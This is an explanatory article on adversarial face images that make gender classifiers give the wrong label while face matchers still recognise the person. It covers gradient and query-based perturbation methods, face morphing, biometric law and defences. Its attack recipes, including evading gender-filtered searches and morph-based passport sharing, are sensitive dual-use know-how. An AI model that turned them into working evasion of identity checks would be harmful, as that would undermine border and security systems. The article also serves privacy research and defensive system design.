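# Adversarial Face Images That Fool Gender Classifiers but Still Match the Right Person

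## Face matching, gender classification and adversarial images

A face recognition system compares photographs of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. A gender classifier labels a single photograph of a face as male or female. Researchers have found that a small, calculated change to the pixels can make a gender classifier output the wrong label while a recognition system still matches the picture to the right person. The picture should look much the same to a human viewer.

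Mirjalili, Raschka and colleagues (2017) point out in *Semi-Adversarial Networks* that anyone with suitable software can estimate a person's age, gender, race or health from face photographs collected for recognition. Some researchers alter images to prevent this. Others worry about how the altered images affect systems that rely on gender classification.

### From photograph to match score

The face matcher, the program that compares faces, works in stages. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), a critical study of facial recognition, lists them as capture, detection and alignment, embedding, comparison and decision. After capture, detection software finds the face, and alignment software shifts, scales and rotates the crop until the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions. Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks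 and defense strategies*, cite a gain in accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63% when the developers of FaceNet, a well-known recognition network, added alignment.

A neural network then turns the crop into a template (or embedding), a list of numbers that the system stores in place of the picture or alongside it. *Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) used templates of 128 numbers from FaceNet and 512 from ArcFace, two widely used networks. To compare two faces, the matcher compares their templates, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity is 1 when the templates point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *AuraMask* (2026), a project on image filters that defeat face recognition, notes that most modern networks use this measure.

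Developers train the network on photographs labelled only with the name or number of the person shown. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is large when the network places two photographs of one person far apart or photographs of two people close together. Ordinary classification would not be enough, according to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), because a system in use has to handle people who were not in the training set. It therefore has to use the distances between photographs to tell people apart. Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, measured how well this works for one ArcFace network. On a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle, photographs of the same person were 0.29 apart on average and photographs of different people 0.996.

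The matcher outputs a match score, which is not a probability. *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a set of slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the scores of several matchers for two photographs of John Lennon taken some years apart. A 2022 algorithm returned 0.383, which is a strong match for that algorithm because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score so high. A 2014 algorithm from another company returned 0.562, which counted as a failure because about one in 500 pairs of different people would reach that score. A score can be interpreted only against a threshold for the same matcher, and the system's owner chooses that threshold.

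Verification is a one-to-one comparison, such as checking a traveller's face against the photograph in a passport. Identification is one-to-many: the system compares a face with every template in a database and returns a list of candidates, which may be empty. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allow a service that checks a claimed identity one false match in 10,000 comparisons, and a service that searches a database one false identification in 1,000 searches. The limit for searches is much harder to meet, because at one false match per 10,000 comparisons, a single search through 12 million faces would return about 1,200 wrong people. A search therefore needs a far stricter threshold, so an altered image that still passes a passport check could fail in a search.

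### Error rates, with a small example

*Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026), a paper on how to report biometric accuracy, defines the false match rate (FMR) as the share of different-person pairs that the system accepts, the false non-match rate (FNMR) as the share of same-person pairs that it rejects, and the true match rate (TMR) as 1 − FNMR. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and usually the TMR too, so a TMR means little on its own. Researchers therefore report it at a fixed FMR. They adjust the threshold until the system accepts the chosen share of different-person pairs, then measure the share of same-person pairs it accepts. The equal error rate (EER) is the error at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are equal. In practice, researchers try many thresholds. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of face verification, used 201, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.005.

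In an invented example, ten same-person pairs score 0.91, 0.86, 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.61, 0.48 and 0.35, and ten different-person pairs score 0.63, 0.50, 0.41, 0.33, 0.28, 0.22, 0.17, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.03. The system accepts any pair that scores at or above the threshold.

| Threshold | FMR | FNMR | TMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.55 | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.49 | 20% | 20% | 80% |
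| 0.40 | 30% | 10% | 90% |

The TMR at an FMR of 10% is 80%, and the EER is 20%. Suppose someone alters one photograph in the pair that scored 0.61, and the score drops to 0.52. The system still accepts the person at a threshold of 0.49 but rejects them at 0.55, so whether "matching survives" an alteration can depend entirely on the threshold.

Face matchers use strict thresholds in practice. For logging in with a face or fingerprint, NIST requires an FMR of one in 10,000 or better and recommends an FNMR below 5%. At the threshold where its EER holds, a matcher with an EER of 1% accepts one different-person pair in 100, which is a hundred times NIST's limit. *Beyond ROC-AUC* finds that many publications still summarise a matcher in a single figure, sometimes with the EER beside it. Such figures can miss damage that appears only at the thresholds used in practice.

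### How software assigns a gender

Gender, like age and ethnicity, is a soft biometric, a trait that describes a person but cannot identify them on its own. The gender classifier of Mirjalili and colleagues is a fairly small network trained on images. It has six convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns, and two further layers that combine them. It outputs a number between 0 for female and 1 for male. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which grows as this number gets further from the picture's label. After five passes through the training part of CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, the network labelled 96.14% of the test pictures correctly.

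Annotators assigned the CelebA gender labels by looking at the pictures, and they had only two labels to choose from. Many researchers contest this practice because a face does not show for certain what a person's gender is, and some people are neither male nor female.

The other way is to train a gender classifier on templates instead of images. *SensitiveNets* (2019) froze a network trained for face verification and trained one extra layer on its output. That layer classified gender accurately even from 10% of the numbers in the template. Terhörst and colleagues trained a larger classifier on templates from CelebA and tested it on people who were not in the training data. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each label, so that the larger group does not dominate) was 98.9% with FaceNet templates and 98.4% with ArcFace templates. On a smaller dataset, Labeled Faces in the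 Wild, it was 98.3% with FaceNet and 83.9% with ArcFace. The researchers attributed the drop with ArcFace partly to a shortage of training data, since they had discarded about half the labels in that dataset as unreliable. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, training on one collection of photographs and testing on another, and still reached 95.8% with ArcFace templates.

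None of these recognition networks was trained with gender labels. Part of the explanation is that if a template identifies a person, and each person has one gender label, the template also determines the label. Öztürk and colleagues write this as H(C | R) = 0, meaning that no uncertainty about the attribute C remains once the template R is known. But this argument applies only to an observer who can look the person up, and the classifiers above also work on strangers.

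For strangers, the explanation is how the network arranges people. The loss does not require any particular arrangement as long as different people are far enough apart, but Leroy and colleagues found male and female faces in visibly separate regions. They took 1,965 celebrities and 40 yes-or-no attributes, and for each attribute compared the distances between people who shared it with the distances between people who did not. The attributes that most influenced the arrangement were those that vary little across photographs of one person, such as being male or bald, rather than those that change, such as smiling. Across five networks, the correlation between an attribute's variability and its influence ranged from −0.57 to −0.66. This makes sense because the network is trained to tell people apart. Two faces of different gender almost never belong to one person, so separating them rules out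 many false matches.

*Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature* (2018), an earlier study of one such network, describes the arrangement as a hierarchy, with identity nested under gender and lighting nested under identity. However, Leroy and colleagues found no attribute that split the space into clean clusters like those individual people form. Stability also can't fully explain which attributes templates encode, because Terhörst and colleagues could read hairstyle, beards and glasses from them, all of which a good matcher should ignore.

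Face matchers and gender classifiers therefore use overlapping information, so it is not obvious that changing an image can mislead a classifier without also making a matcher less accurate.

### Computing the change

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a model give a wrong answer. The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x* = x + ε·sign(∇L)

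Here x is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and x* is the altered one. L is the gender classifier's loss on the image, which training reduces and the attack increases. The gradient ∇L holds one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only the sign of each number, as +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is zero). The step size is ε, so each pixel moves up or down by ε in whichever direction increases the loss.

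Such small changes are enough because their effects on the loss add up across the image. A grey-scale image of 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε is 0.03 (under 8 of the 255 grey levels), and every entry of the gradient has size 0.001, then to a first approximation the loss rises by 50,176 × 0.001 × 0.03, or about 1.5. That would lower a classifier's probability for the correct label from 90% to about 20%. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the loss by only about 0.007, because the effects of its pixel changes mostly cancel. A classifier can therefore cope well with grainy photographs and still fail on adversarial images.

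FGSM assumes that the gradient stays the same over the whole step, and in a deep network it doesn't. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇L(xₜ)))

The image after t steps is xₜ, and α is a step size smaller than ε. The projection Π pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value or left the valid range. With a limit of 8 grey levels, for example, one might take ten steps of 2 levels each. The final image differs from the original by no more than an FGSM image would, but the search has followed the bends in the loss and usually finds a stronger perturbation. (The name says descent although the loss goes up. It comes from the convention of minimising, and here one minimises −L.)

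Both methods need the gradient, so they require access to the model. Kilany and Mahfouz call the setting white-box when the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, and black-box otherwise. Black-box attackers commonly compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real target. An intermediate approach is to train a network to produce perturbations while the target model is available, then run the network without the target. Semi-adversarial networks, which learn to alter a face so that gender classifiers fail but face matchers succeed, build on this idea.

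Whoever makes the image wants the perturbation to transfer to gender classifiers they have never seen, but not to the face matcher.

### Wrong gender, same match

The altered photograph must meet two conditions. Let x be a photograph whose gender label y the gender classifier G predicts correctly, and let x* be the altered version. Let r be a reference photograph in the system, M the face matcher and τ its threshold.

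1. G(x*) ≠ y: the classifier now outputs the wrong gender.
2. M(x*, r) and M(x, r) fall on the same side of τ: the match decision has not changed.

Mirjalili and colleagues set a slightly stricter standard, in which the match scores themselves should not suffer and the altered picture should look similar to the original. Condition 2 is weaker because it lets the score change as long as it does not cross the threshold, but the decision is what the person at the passport gate experiences. The choice of r also affects how hard the test is. Comparing x* with the photograph it was made from is easy because pose, lighting and expression are identical. A realistic test uses a different, unaltered photograph of the same person. It should also include photographs of other people, since an alteration that made the person match a stranger would change a decision too.

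FGSM and PGD do not by themselves enforce condition 2. If L measures only the gender error, the altered image may no longer match the right person, so one has to check. Alternatively, one can add a term to L that penalises any change in the template.

Most research on adversarial faces targets identity rather than gender. In what Kilany and Mahfouz call obfuscation, and others call evasion, a person alters a picture so that the system fails to recognise them. In impersonation, the aim is to pass as somebody else. *AdvBiom* (2023) trains a network to produce both kinds of image. For obfuscation, it minimises the cosine similarity between the templates of the original and the altered face, and for impersonation it maximises the similarity to a chosen victim. Both attacks succeed by changing the match decision, which a perturbation aimed at gender must leave intact. Evidence that matchers are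 easy to fool therefore suggests that condition 2 is harder to meet, since it shows that small changes to an image can move its template a long way.

### Attack or protection

*AuraMask* also lowers the similarity between the templates of an original and an altered face, much as an obfuscation attack does, but its developers describe this as a defence for people who do not want software to recognise them. The mathematics is the same, but the two differ in who alters the face and against whom.

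The same holds for gender. If a woman alters her photograph before uploading it, and a company that sorts users by gender for advertising classifies her as a man, she has protected herself. If she submits the same file to a system that uses gender as an extra check on identity or to narrow a search, the system's operator would call it an attack. Papers also differ on who the "attacker" is. Kilany and Mahfouz use the word for the person who alters the image, while Öztürk and colleagues use it for the person who trains a classifier to read gender from stolen or shared templates.

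In the security view, a gender classifier that can be fooled by changing pixels by a few grey levels is a weak point in any biometric system that depends on it. Mirjalili and colleagues note that soft biometrics can improve recognition, which gives operators a reason to use them and makes a wrong reading harmful. They themselves take the privacy view, in which the same weakness is useful because it lets a person or a database keep a face recognisable while hiding a trait that nobody had permission to extract. The ideal result for privacy is a classifier that can only guess, because anyone who knew a classifier was always wrong could reverse its answers to learn the gender.

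Sceptics argue that the effect may not last. An operator can process the image to remove the perturbation before classifying it, which researchers call purification, or train a new classifier on altered images and measure how much gender information remains.

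## The security view: a gender classifier as a weak point in a biometric system

An attack meant to hide someone from a face matcher can be noticed because it lowers the match score. If an attack changes only the gender label, the score stays high, and an operator who checks only the score has no reason to suspect the photograph. The system may then act on a false label, and the harm depends on what it uses gender for.

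### Where gender enters the system

In *Soft Biometric Traits for Personal Recognition Systems* (2004), Jain, Dass and Nandakumar observed that many biometric systems recorded gender, age and height at enrolment but rarely used them for recognition. They proposed adding such traits to the evidence from a face or fingerprint. *What Else Does Your Biometric Data Reveal?*, a survey of soft biometrics by Dantcheva, Elia and Ross, describes several ways to use these traits.

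The simplest use of a gender classifier in a biometric system is to reject a match when the genders differ. *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (Rozsa, Günther and colleagues, 2016) mentions this use at the start. If a passport belongs to a woman and the software labels the traveller's face male, the system refuses the traveller even if the match score is high. This rule should stop some impostors whom the matcher would accept. But an attacker who can already fool the matcher might get round the rule by altering the same photograph a little more.

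Gender can also narrow a search. Dantcheva and colleagues describe filtering a large database by gender, age, hair colour or skin colour so that the matcher has fewer faces to compare. If half the people in the database are women, a gender filter halves both the number of comparisons and the expected number of wrong candidates. But a wrong label sends the search to the wrong half of the database, so the matcher never compares the face with the person's own record.

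A less drastic option is to let gender raise or lower the probability of each candidate. Dantcheva and colleagues give the formula, which is Bayes' rule:

P(wᵢ | x, y) = p(y | wᵢ) · P(wᵢ | x) / Σⱼ p(y | wⱼ) · P(wⱼ | x)

Here P(wᵢ | x) is the probability that the photograph shows person wᵢ, based on the face alone. The system must first convert the match score into this probability. The gender reading is y, and p(y | wᵢ) is the chance that the classifier would give this reading for person wᵢ. The sum runs over everyone in the database and makes the results add up to 1.

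In an invented example, the matcher gives a 90% probability that a photograph shows a certain woman and a 10% probability that it shows a man who looks like her. The photograph does show the woman, and the gender classifier is right 97% of the time. If the classifier outputs "female", her probability rises to 99.7%. If an attack flips the label to "male", her probability falls to about 22%, and the man becomes the leading candidate with 78%. The false label has this much effect because the formula assumes 97% reliability, which holds only for unaltered photographs.

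Finally, a system can use the gender label alone to decide who gets in. Giggle, an Australian social app for women, launched in early 2020 and asked each new user for a selfie. Another company's software then assessed whether the face was a woman's, according to *Not a giggling matter*, a commentary by the law firm Sparke Helmore. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists 2020 and 2022 press coverage of this check, including complaints that it discriminated against women of colour.

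Age estimation can control access in the same way. Dantcheva and colleagues mention systems that would keep children away from certain films and websites, or out of bars and liquor stores. In both cases, a single wrong label is enough to admit someone, because the system uses no other evidence.

### A search that misses people

Another invented example shows how many correct matches a gender filter can block. An agency runs 1,000 searches, each for a person in its database. The gender filter is right 97% of the time, and the matcher finds 98% of the people the filter doesn't exclude. Both have to succeed, so the agency gets about 1,000 × 0.97 × 0.98 = 951 hits. Now suppose an attack makes 60% of the gender labels wrong.

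| Search | Correct gender labels | Hits per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | not used | 980 |
| Filter, unaltered photographs | 97% | 951 |
| Filter, altered photographs | 40% | 392 |

The matcher is as accurate in the last row as in the first. If the agency tested it separately on the altered photographs, it would still find 98% of the people. The calculation assumes that the matcher and the filter fail independently, but this assumption has little effect on the result. Depending on how far their failures overlap, the agency would get between 950 and 970 hits before the attack and between 380 and 400 after it.

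The failures are also hard to notice, which would benefit a wanted person. When the filter excludes the right person, the search returns an empty list or a list of other people, as it would for someone who had never enrolled.

The attacker's task depends on how the agency records gender at enrolment. If the agency takes it from identity documents, the attacker has to alter each new photograph used for a search. If software assigns gender to the enrolled photographs as well, altering one of them could be enough, because the system would file the person under the wrong gender and later searches with ordinary photographs would miss them.

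### Flipping attributes on CelebA

Rozsa and colleagues were early to test whether small perturbations could change labels of this kind. They trained 40 separate networks on CelebA, one for each attribute, such as "Male", "Young" or "Wearing Hat". Each network had 16 layers and was trained to output a score f(x) near +1 if the attribute was present and near −1 if it was absent. A score above zero counted as "present". On average, the networks got about 9.20% of the test labels wrong, compared with 12.70% for the best earlier system.

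They then introduced the fast flipping attribute (FFA) method. For a face that the network labels male, the perturbation is

η = −w · ∂f(x)/∂x

where w is the size of the step. Moving against the derivative lowers the score until it drops below zero and the label flips. For a face with a negative score, the sign is reversed. Unlike FGSM, the method does not need the true label, since it simply pushes the score towards the other side.

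FFA also keeps the size of each pixel's derivative, so it makes larger changes where they affect the score more. To a first approximation, the score falls by w times the squared length of the gradient. It reaches zero when the length of the perturbation equals the score divided by the length of the gradient. A face is therefore easy to flip if its score is close to zero or changes steeply with the pixels.

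To find the smallest change that works, the researchers doubled w until the label flipped, then repeatedly halved the last interval. They rounded the result to whole grey levels, as in an ordinary image file, and counted it as a success only if its structural similarity to the original was at least 0.95 out of 1.

In *Facial Attributes*, an extended version of the study, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018) tested the fast flipping attribute (FFA) method and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on 1,000 images from the CelebA training set. The networks had correctly predicted 36,210 of the images' 40,000 attribute labels. FFA flipped 36.6% of these correct labels, and FGSM flipped 23.0%. When the researchers recomputed the gradient after each small step, FFA flipped 59.7%.

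Success varied greatly between attributes. In the 2016 paper, FFA could flip every image for "Young" and "Big Nose" but only a few for "Double Chin". Neither paper states a figure for "Male", and both show it only as a bar in a chart of 40 attributes. The 60% in the invented search is close to the average over all attributes, not a measured rate for gender. The result for "Young" suggests that age gates could also be fooled, although this label records whether a celebrity looks young to an annotator, which is very different from deciding whether somebody is under 18.

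Better accuracy did not make the classifiers safer. A single network that predicts all 40 attributes at once made slightly fewer errors on the test set (9.06%), yet FFA with repeated steps flipped 73.8% of its correct labels. Further training did not help much either, since more than 30% of the perturbations made against networks early in training still worked on the finished ones. An operator who only trains a classifier for longer may therefore stay exposed to images made against an older version.

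Rozsa and colleagues also introduced "natural adversarial" images, which are ordinary photographs that a network misclassifies but would classify correctly after an imperceptible change, such as a photograph of a man labelled female. They found that such a change could correct 2,753 of the 3,790 wrong labels, or nearly 73%, even though the networks had seen these photographs in training. These errors make attacks harder to investigate, because when a face looks male to a human but the software labels it female, the photograph may be an attack or one of the classifier's usual mistakes.

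The experiments leave two large gaps in the evidence for the security view. The researchers had full access to the networks, which an outsider normally wouldn't have. They also didn't run a face matcher on the altered images, so the study can't show whether those images would still match the right person.

### How realistic is the attack?

There seems to be no public count of the systems that use gender to reject matches, filter searches or adjust scores. Most of the uses that Dantcheva and colleagues describe come from research proposals. The commercial products they mention estimate the age and gender of customers to choose advertisements, where a wrong label costs little. Giggle is a documented case of a gender gate, but it shut down in 2022, according to INTO's *TERF app developer is appealing federal court's discrimination ruling*. (TERF stands for trans-exclusionary radical feminist.)

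There also seems to be no public record of anyone using an adversarial image to fool a gender check in a real system. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because an attack that leaves the match score intact could easily go unnoticed. But it means the case for treating the classifier as a weak point rests on laboratory results and on reasoning about how such systems work.

The attacker's first difficulty is that FFA needs the classifier's gradient, and developers usually keep their models' parameters private, as Kilany and Mahfouz point out. An outsider therefore has to make the images using another model and rely on them to fool the target classifier too. An attacker with access to the training data could tamper with that instead. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Demographic Fairness in Face Attribute Recognition*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues added altered photographs to a training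 set to bias a classifier against a chosen group.

The second difficulty is getting the image into the system. If a service accepts uploaded files, the attacker controls every pixel, at least until the service resizes or compresses the picture. *Biometrics* (2021), a review of the security of biometric systems, notes that adversarial faces do not require the attacker to participate actively during verification, whereas an attacker using a mask or a replayed video has to present it to the camera.

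At a border gate, the camera takes the picture, so the traveller cannot add two grey levels to one pixel and subtract two from the next. Small differences in lighting or pose would hide such a pattern anyway. An attacker taking a live selfie at home on their own phone might still replace the camera's output with a prepared file, so a live selfie is safer than an upload only if the app can tell that the picture comes from the camera.

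Larger, visible changes are more likely to work in front of a camera. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, 2019) describes an attack that alters visible facial attributes that a person could reproduce physically. Researchers have also fooled face recognition with specially patterned glasses. However, anyone willing to change their appearance visibly could also try make-up, a wig or a false beard, which require no calculation.

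A similar objection applies to services that check only a selfie, such as Giggle, because the easiest way past the check is to upload a photograph of somebody else. An adversarial image becomes useful when the service also compares the selfie with an identity document or an earlier photograph, because the attacker then needs an image that still matches it but that the classifier assigns the wrong gender. The threat is therefore most serious for systems that combine face matching with an attribute check and accept images the user could have edited.

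### What defenders can do now

A 2025 competition gives an idea of current defences, though it covered attacks on identity and not on gender labels. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes its two tasks, which were detecting altered face images and building a matcher that still works on them. The organisers made their gradient-based attacks with a public ArcFace model, which was not among the systems under test. The final test also included attack types that were not in the training data.

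The best detector overall missed 0.19% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 3.47% of the clean ones. Another missed 8.73% but flagged only 0.43% of the clean images. For a service with 10,000 honest sign-ups, the first would raise 347 false alarms and the second 43.

The second detector did especially badly on images with a grid of black lines, an attack type missing from its training data. It scored 0.773 on these images, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector trained on perturbations aimed at identity may also do badly on those aimed at gender, so a designer would need to test it on both.

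Results for the matchers were worse. The winning team blurred each image slightly before matching it. One gradient-based attack then prevented recognition in only 14% of attempts, but another did so in 41%. The grid of lines prevented recognition in 71% of attempts, and an attack that corrupts the most significant bit of each pixel value did so in 82%. The last two attacks leave marks that a human would notice. The winning matcher had an equal error rate of 4.11% on unaltered photographs, so these figures may not carry over to stronger commercial systems.

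Tremoço and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it changed the match decision. An attack on gender is meant to leave that decision unchanged, so it would count as a failure in their second task. A system could therefore do well in this kind of test and still accept images that mislead its gender classifier.

### Advice for system designers

A high match score is evidence that two photographs show the same person, but not that the photographs are unaltered. A designer who needs to know whether an image is genuine has to check this separately, before any part of the system uses the image. The more direct method is to control the capture, for example by taking the photograph at a staffed desk. Detection software can help with uploaded files, although *Biometrics* warns that a separate detection step is cumbersome and requires more computation.

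The system can use gender to decide which records to compare first without excluding the rest. In the invented example, searching the other half of the database whenever the first half yields no match would recover most of the lost hits, though those searches would cover the whole database. Some hits would still be lost, because a stranger in the first half may score high enough to end the search early.

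For a combined score, the designer can assume that the classifier is less reliable than its test results suggest. If the formula uses 75% instead of 97% in the example with the woman and the man, a flipped label lowers her probability from 90% to 75%, which no longer reverses the result. With a correct label, she reaches 96.4% instead of 99.7%, so the system loses a little accuracy on unaltered photographs.

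An attribute label should not decide access on its own. Adding a human reviewer does not necessarily solve the problem, as Giggle's history shows. The software admitted Roxanne Tickle, a transgender woman, in 2021. The company later blocked her after its chief executive looked at the selfie and decided that it showed a man, according to LSJ's *Tickle v Giggle*. In *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia found that the company had directly discriminated against her twice, by excluding her and by refusing to readmit her on the basis of how she looked in the selfie, and awarded her 20,000 Australian dollars. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal (Watson, 2026, *High Court rejects Sall Grover appeal in long-running gender case*).

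In that case, the software and the reviewer disagreed when they tried to judge gender from a face, even though nobody had attacked the system. A service that may lawfully restrict access by gender or age needs evidence from outside the photograph, such as an official record, and a way for people to challenge a refusal. Tickle's birth certificate, for example, records her as female. Asking for documents means collecting more personal data than a selfie check would, so the designer has to weigh the loss of privacy against the risk of a wrong label.

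## The privacy view: altering one image at a time to hide gender

Online forms often let people decline to state their gender, age or race. In the doctoral thesis *Semi-Adversarial Networks for Imparting Demographic Privacy to Face Images*, Mirjalili (2020) argues that declining no longer protects them, because software can estimate the missing answers from a photograph in the same database.

Researchers who take the privacy view argue that someone who provides a face image for recognition has agreed only to be recognised. Mirjalili and Ross (2017), in *Soft Biometric Privacy*, object that software can extract age, gender and health attributes from such data without the person's agreement. People also can't always avoid being recorded. Melzi (2025), in *Cancelable Face Biometrics With Soft-Biometric Privacy Enhancement*, mentions public surveillance and workplace monitoring, and warns of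 function creep, in which data collected for one purpose is later used for others.

About half the population shares a person's gender, but Mirjalili notes that such traits can identify people in combination. The privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney put names to anonymous medical records by using details of this kind to link them to a voter list. Mirjalili also mentions that some employers showed job advertisements on Facebook only to men. Companies may have their own reasons to hide gender. For example, an online shop that pays a contractor for face recognition has to send it the pictures, but may not want competitors to learn what share of its customers are women.

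### What European law covers

Mirjalili relies on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, but reads it more strictly than its text supports. Article 5 requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and prohibits later processing that is incompatible with those purposes. Compatible further uses are allowed, and consent is one of six possible legal grounds for processing. In the thesis, Mirjalili describes Article 5 as a ban on any use beyond the stated purpose and treats consent as a requirement for all processing. Even under the correct reading, a gym that photographs its members to control the entrance would still find it hard to justify sorting the pictures by gender for advertisers.

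Article 9 gives extra protection to special categories of data, which an organisation may process only under an exception such as explicit consent. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, health, sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify a person uniquely, but not gender or age. A template that the gym uses to recognise a member is therefore in a special category, while the label "female" computed from her photograph is ordinary personal data.

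An ethnic label would have the stronger protection of the GDPR's Article 9 even if software had only inferred it, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the article also covers data that indirectly reveal a listed trait. In *An Adversarial Perturbation Approach Against CNN-based Soft Biometrics Detection*, Marrone and Sansone (2019) call ethnicity one of the most critical soft biometrics and design printed stickers to hide it from software.

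The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, makes a similar distinction. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, but the ban does not mention gender. The Act also classes biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected" attributes as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Its preamble links this phrase to the GDPR's special categories. That suggests a gender classifier falls outside this high-risk category, though the word "protected" leaves some room for argument because EU equality law prohibits sex discrimination. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

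Another rule, which does apply to gender, requires anyone who uses a biometric categorisation system to inform the people exposed to it, apart from some uses in law enforcement. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and the preamble lists sex as one such category.

European law therefore restricts reading gender from faces but does not ban it. Mirjalili argues in the thesis that even a ban would not be enough, pointing out that shops install cameras even though theft is illegal. Altering the photograph is meant as a similar technical safeguard, and it works only if nobody who wants to read the gender has the original.

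### Blending two faces

Software could turn a male face into a female one long before anyone used this for privacy, but its designers mostly ignored whether the person could still be recognised. In *Privacy of Facial Soft Biometrics*, Othman and Ross (2014) set out to suppress gender while keeping the face recognisable. They morphed each photograph with a face of the opposite gender.

To make a morph, software usually locates corresponding points on both faces, such as the corners of the eyes, and moves them to positions in between. It then mixes the pixel values, so that each new pixel is (1 − *a*) times the first face's pixel plus *a* times the second's, where *a* is the second face's share. Raising *a* gradually suppresses the gender of the first face.

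When a man's face and a woman's are blended equally, his altered image is identical to hers. A gender classifier has to give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. This is a form of k-anonymity, a database privacy principle under which nobody can distinguish a record from at least k − 1 others. Here k is 2. Mirjalili tested the method on MUCT, a collection of photographs of 276 people, and two classifiers mislabelled 50.2% and 51.9% of the mixed faces, which is close to ideal for privacy.

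Blending a woman's face with a man's also mixes their identities. Suppose two photographs of the woman have a cosine similarity of 0.70, while hers and the man's have a similarity of 0. If the template of their morph lay halfway between the two, its similarity to her other photograph would be 0.70/√2, or about 0.49. A system with a strict threshold might then reject her. One with a lenient threshold could accept her, but it would also accept the man, since his other photographs would score about the same. Two people could use such a morph to share one passport, which border authorities know as a morphing attack.

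Real networks may not place a morph exactly halfway, but the direction of the effect is clear. Mirjalili also notes ghosting (faint traces of the second face) and found in a later comparison that mixing faces harmed matching more than altering them with a trained network did.

### Changing a face triangle by triangle

Mirjalili and Ross wanted to change only what a particular gender classifier responds to. Mirjalili's thesis describes the method in detail:

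1. A program marks 77 points on the face and searches a gallery for another face whose points have the most similar arrangement.
2. It joins the points into a mesh of triangles and warps each triangle of the gallery face to fit the corresponding one in the photograph.
3. For one triangle at a time, it makes two trial pictures. One moves the pixels 5% of the way towards the gallery face, and the other moves them equally far in the opposite direction.
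4. The gender classifier scores both pictures, and the program keeps the one that looks less like the person's true gender to the classifier.
5. The program works through the triangles repeatedly until the label has flipped by a small margin, or until it reaches a limit of 40 iterations.

Inside a triangle, the new picture is

X′ = (1 − α)·X + α·C

where X is the current picture, C is the warped gallery face, and α is 0.05 or −0.05. If a pixel has the value 100 and its counterpart in the gallery face has 140, the trials give it 102 and 98. The program compares them by the cost

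J = s·f(X′)

where f is the classifier's score, positive for male and negative for female, and s is +1 for a man and −1 for a woman. The cost is positive as long as the classifier is right, and the search ends when it falls to −0.1. In one example, a man's photograph started with a score of 1.7 and ended at −0.1.

The gallery face need not be of the opposite gender, because the program can move away from it as well as towards it. Unlike FGSM, the program doesn't need the classifier's gradient. It only compares the classifier's outputs, so it can be used on commercial software whose inner workings are secret, if the software can be run often enough. Each change requires two outputs. With IntraFace, a gender classifier from academic research, a successful alteration took an average of about 1,085 changes for a man's face and 667 for a woman's. With a commercial classifier, the averages were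 1,592 and 782.

The search does not use the face matcher. Its objective function has no term for the match score, so the program would continue even if the picture no longer matched. Mirjalili and Ross present the method as one that retains the match, but it protects the match only indirectly, by leaving the shape of the face alone, taking small steps and stopping soon after the gender label flips.

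The researchers then tested matching with a commercial matcher and a research network, including comparisons between altered and unaltered photographs. Same-person and different-person scores remained well separated, and the curves of true match rate (TMR) against false match rate (FMR) changed little in most cases. However, Mirjalili gives no TMR at a fixed FMR for this method, so the effect at strict thresholds is hard to judge.

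The table shows how many pictures the two gender classifiers labelled wrongly, on MUCT and on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW).

| Pictures | IntraFace, MUCT | Commercial, MUCT | IntraFace, LFW | Commercial, LFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.9% | 5.1% | 10.5% | 2.7% |
| Altered with IntraFace as guide | 76.6% | 5.4% | 90.0% | 2.5% |
| Altered with the commercial classifier as guide | 24.1% | 90.1% | 24.3% | 68.6% |
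| Face mixing | 50.2% | 51.9% | 55.5% | 45.0% |

The method usually fools the classifier that guides it, but on MUCT it worked better for pictures of men than for pictures of women. Before the alteration, IntraFace correctly labelled 1,762 of 1,779 pictures of men and 1,300 of 1,821 pictures of women. Afterwards, it still correctly labelled 276 of the men's pictures and 566 of the women's, leaving about 16% and 31% unprotected.

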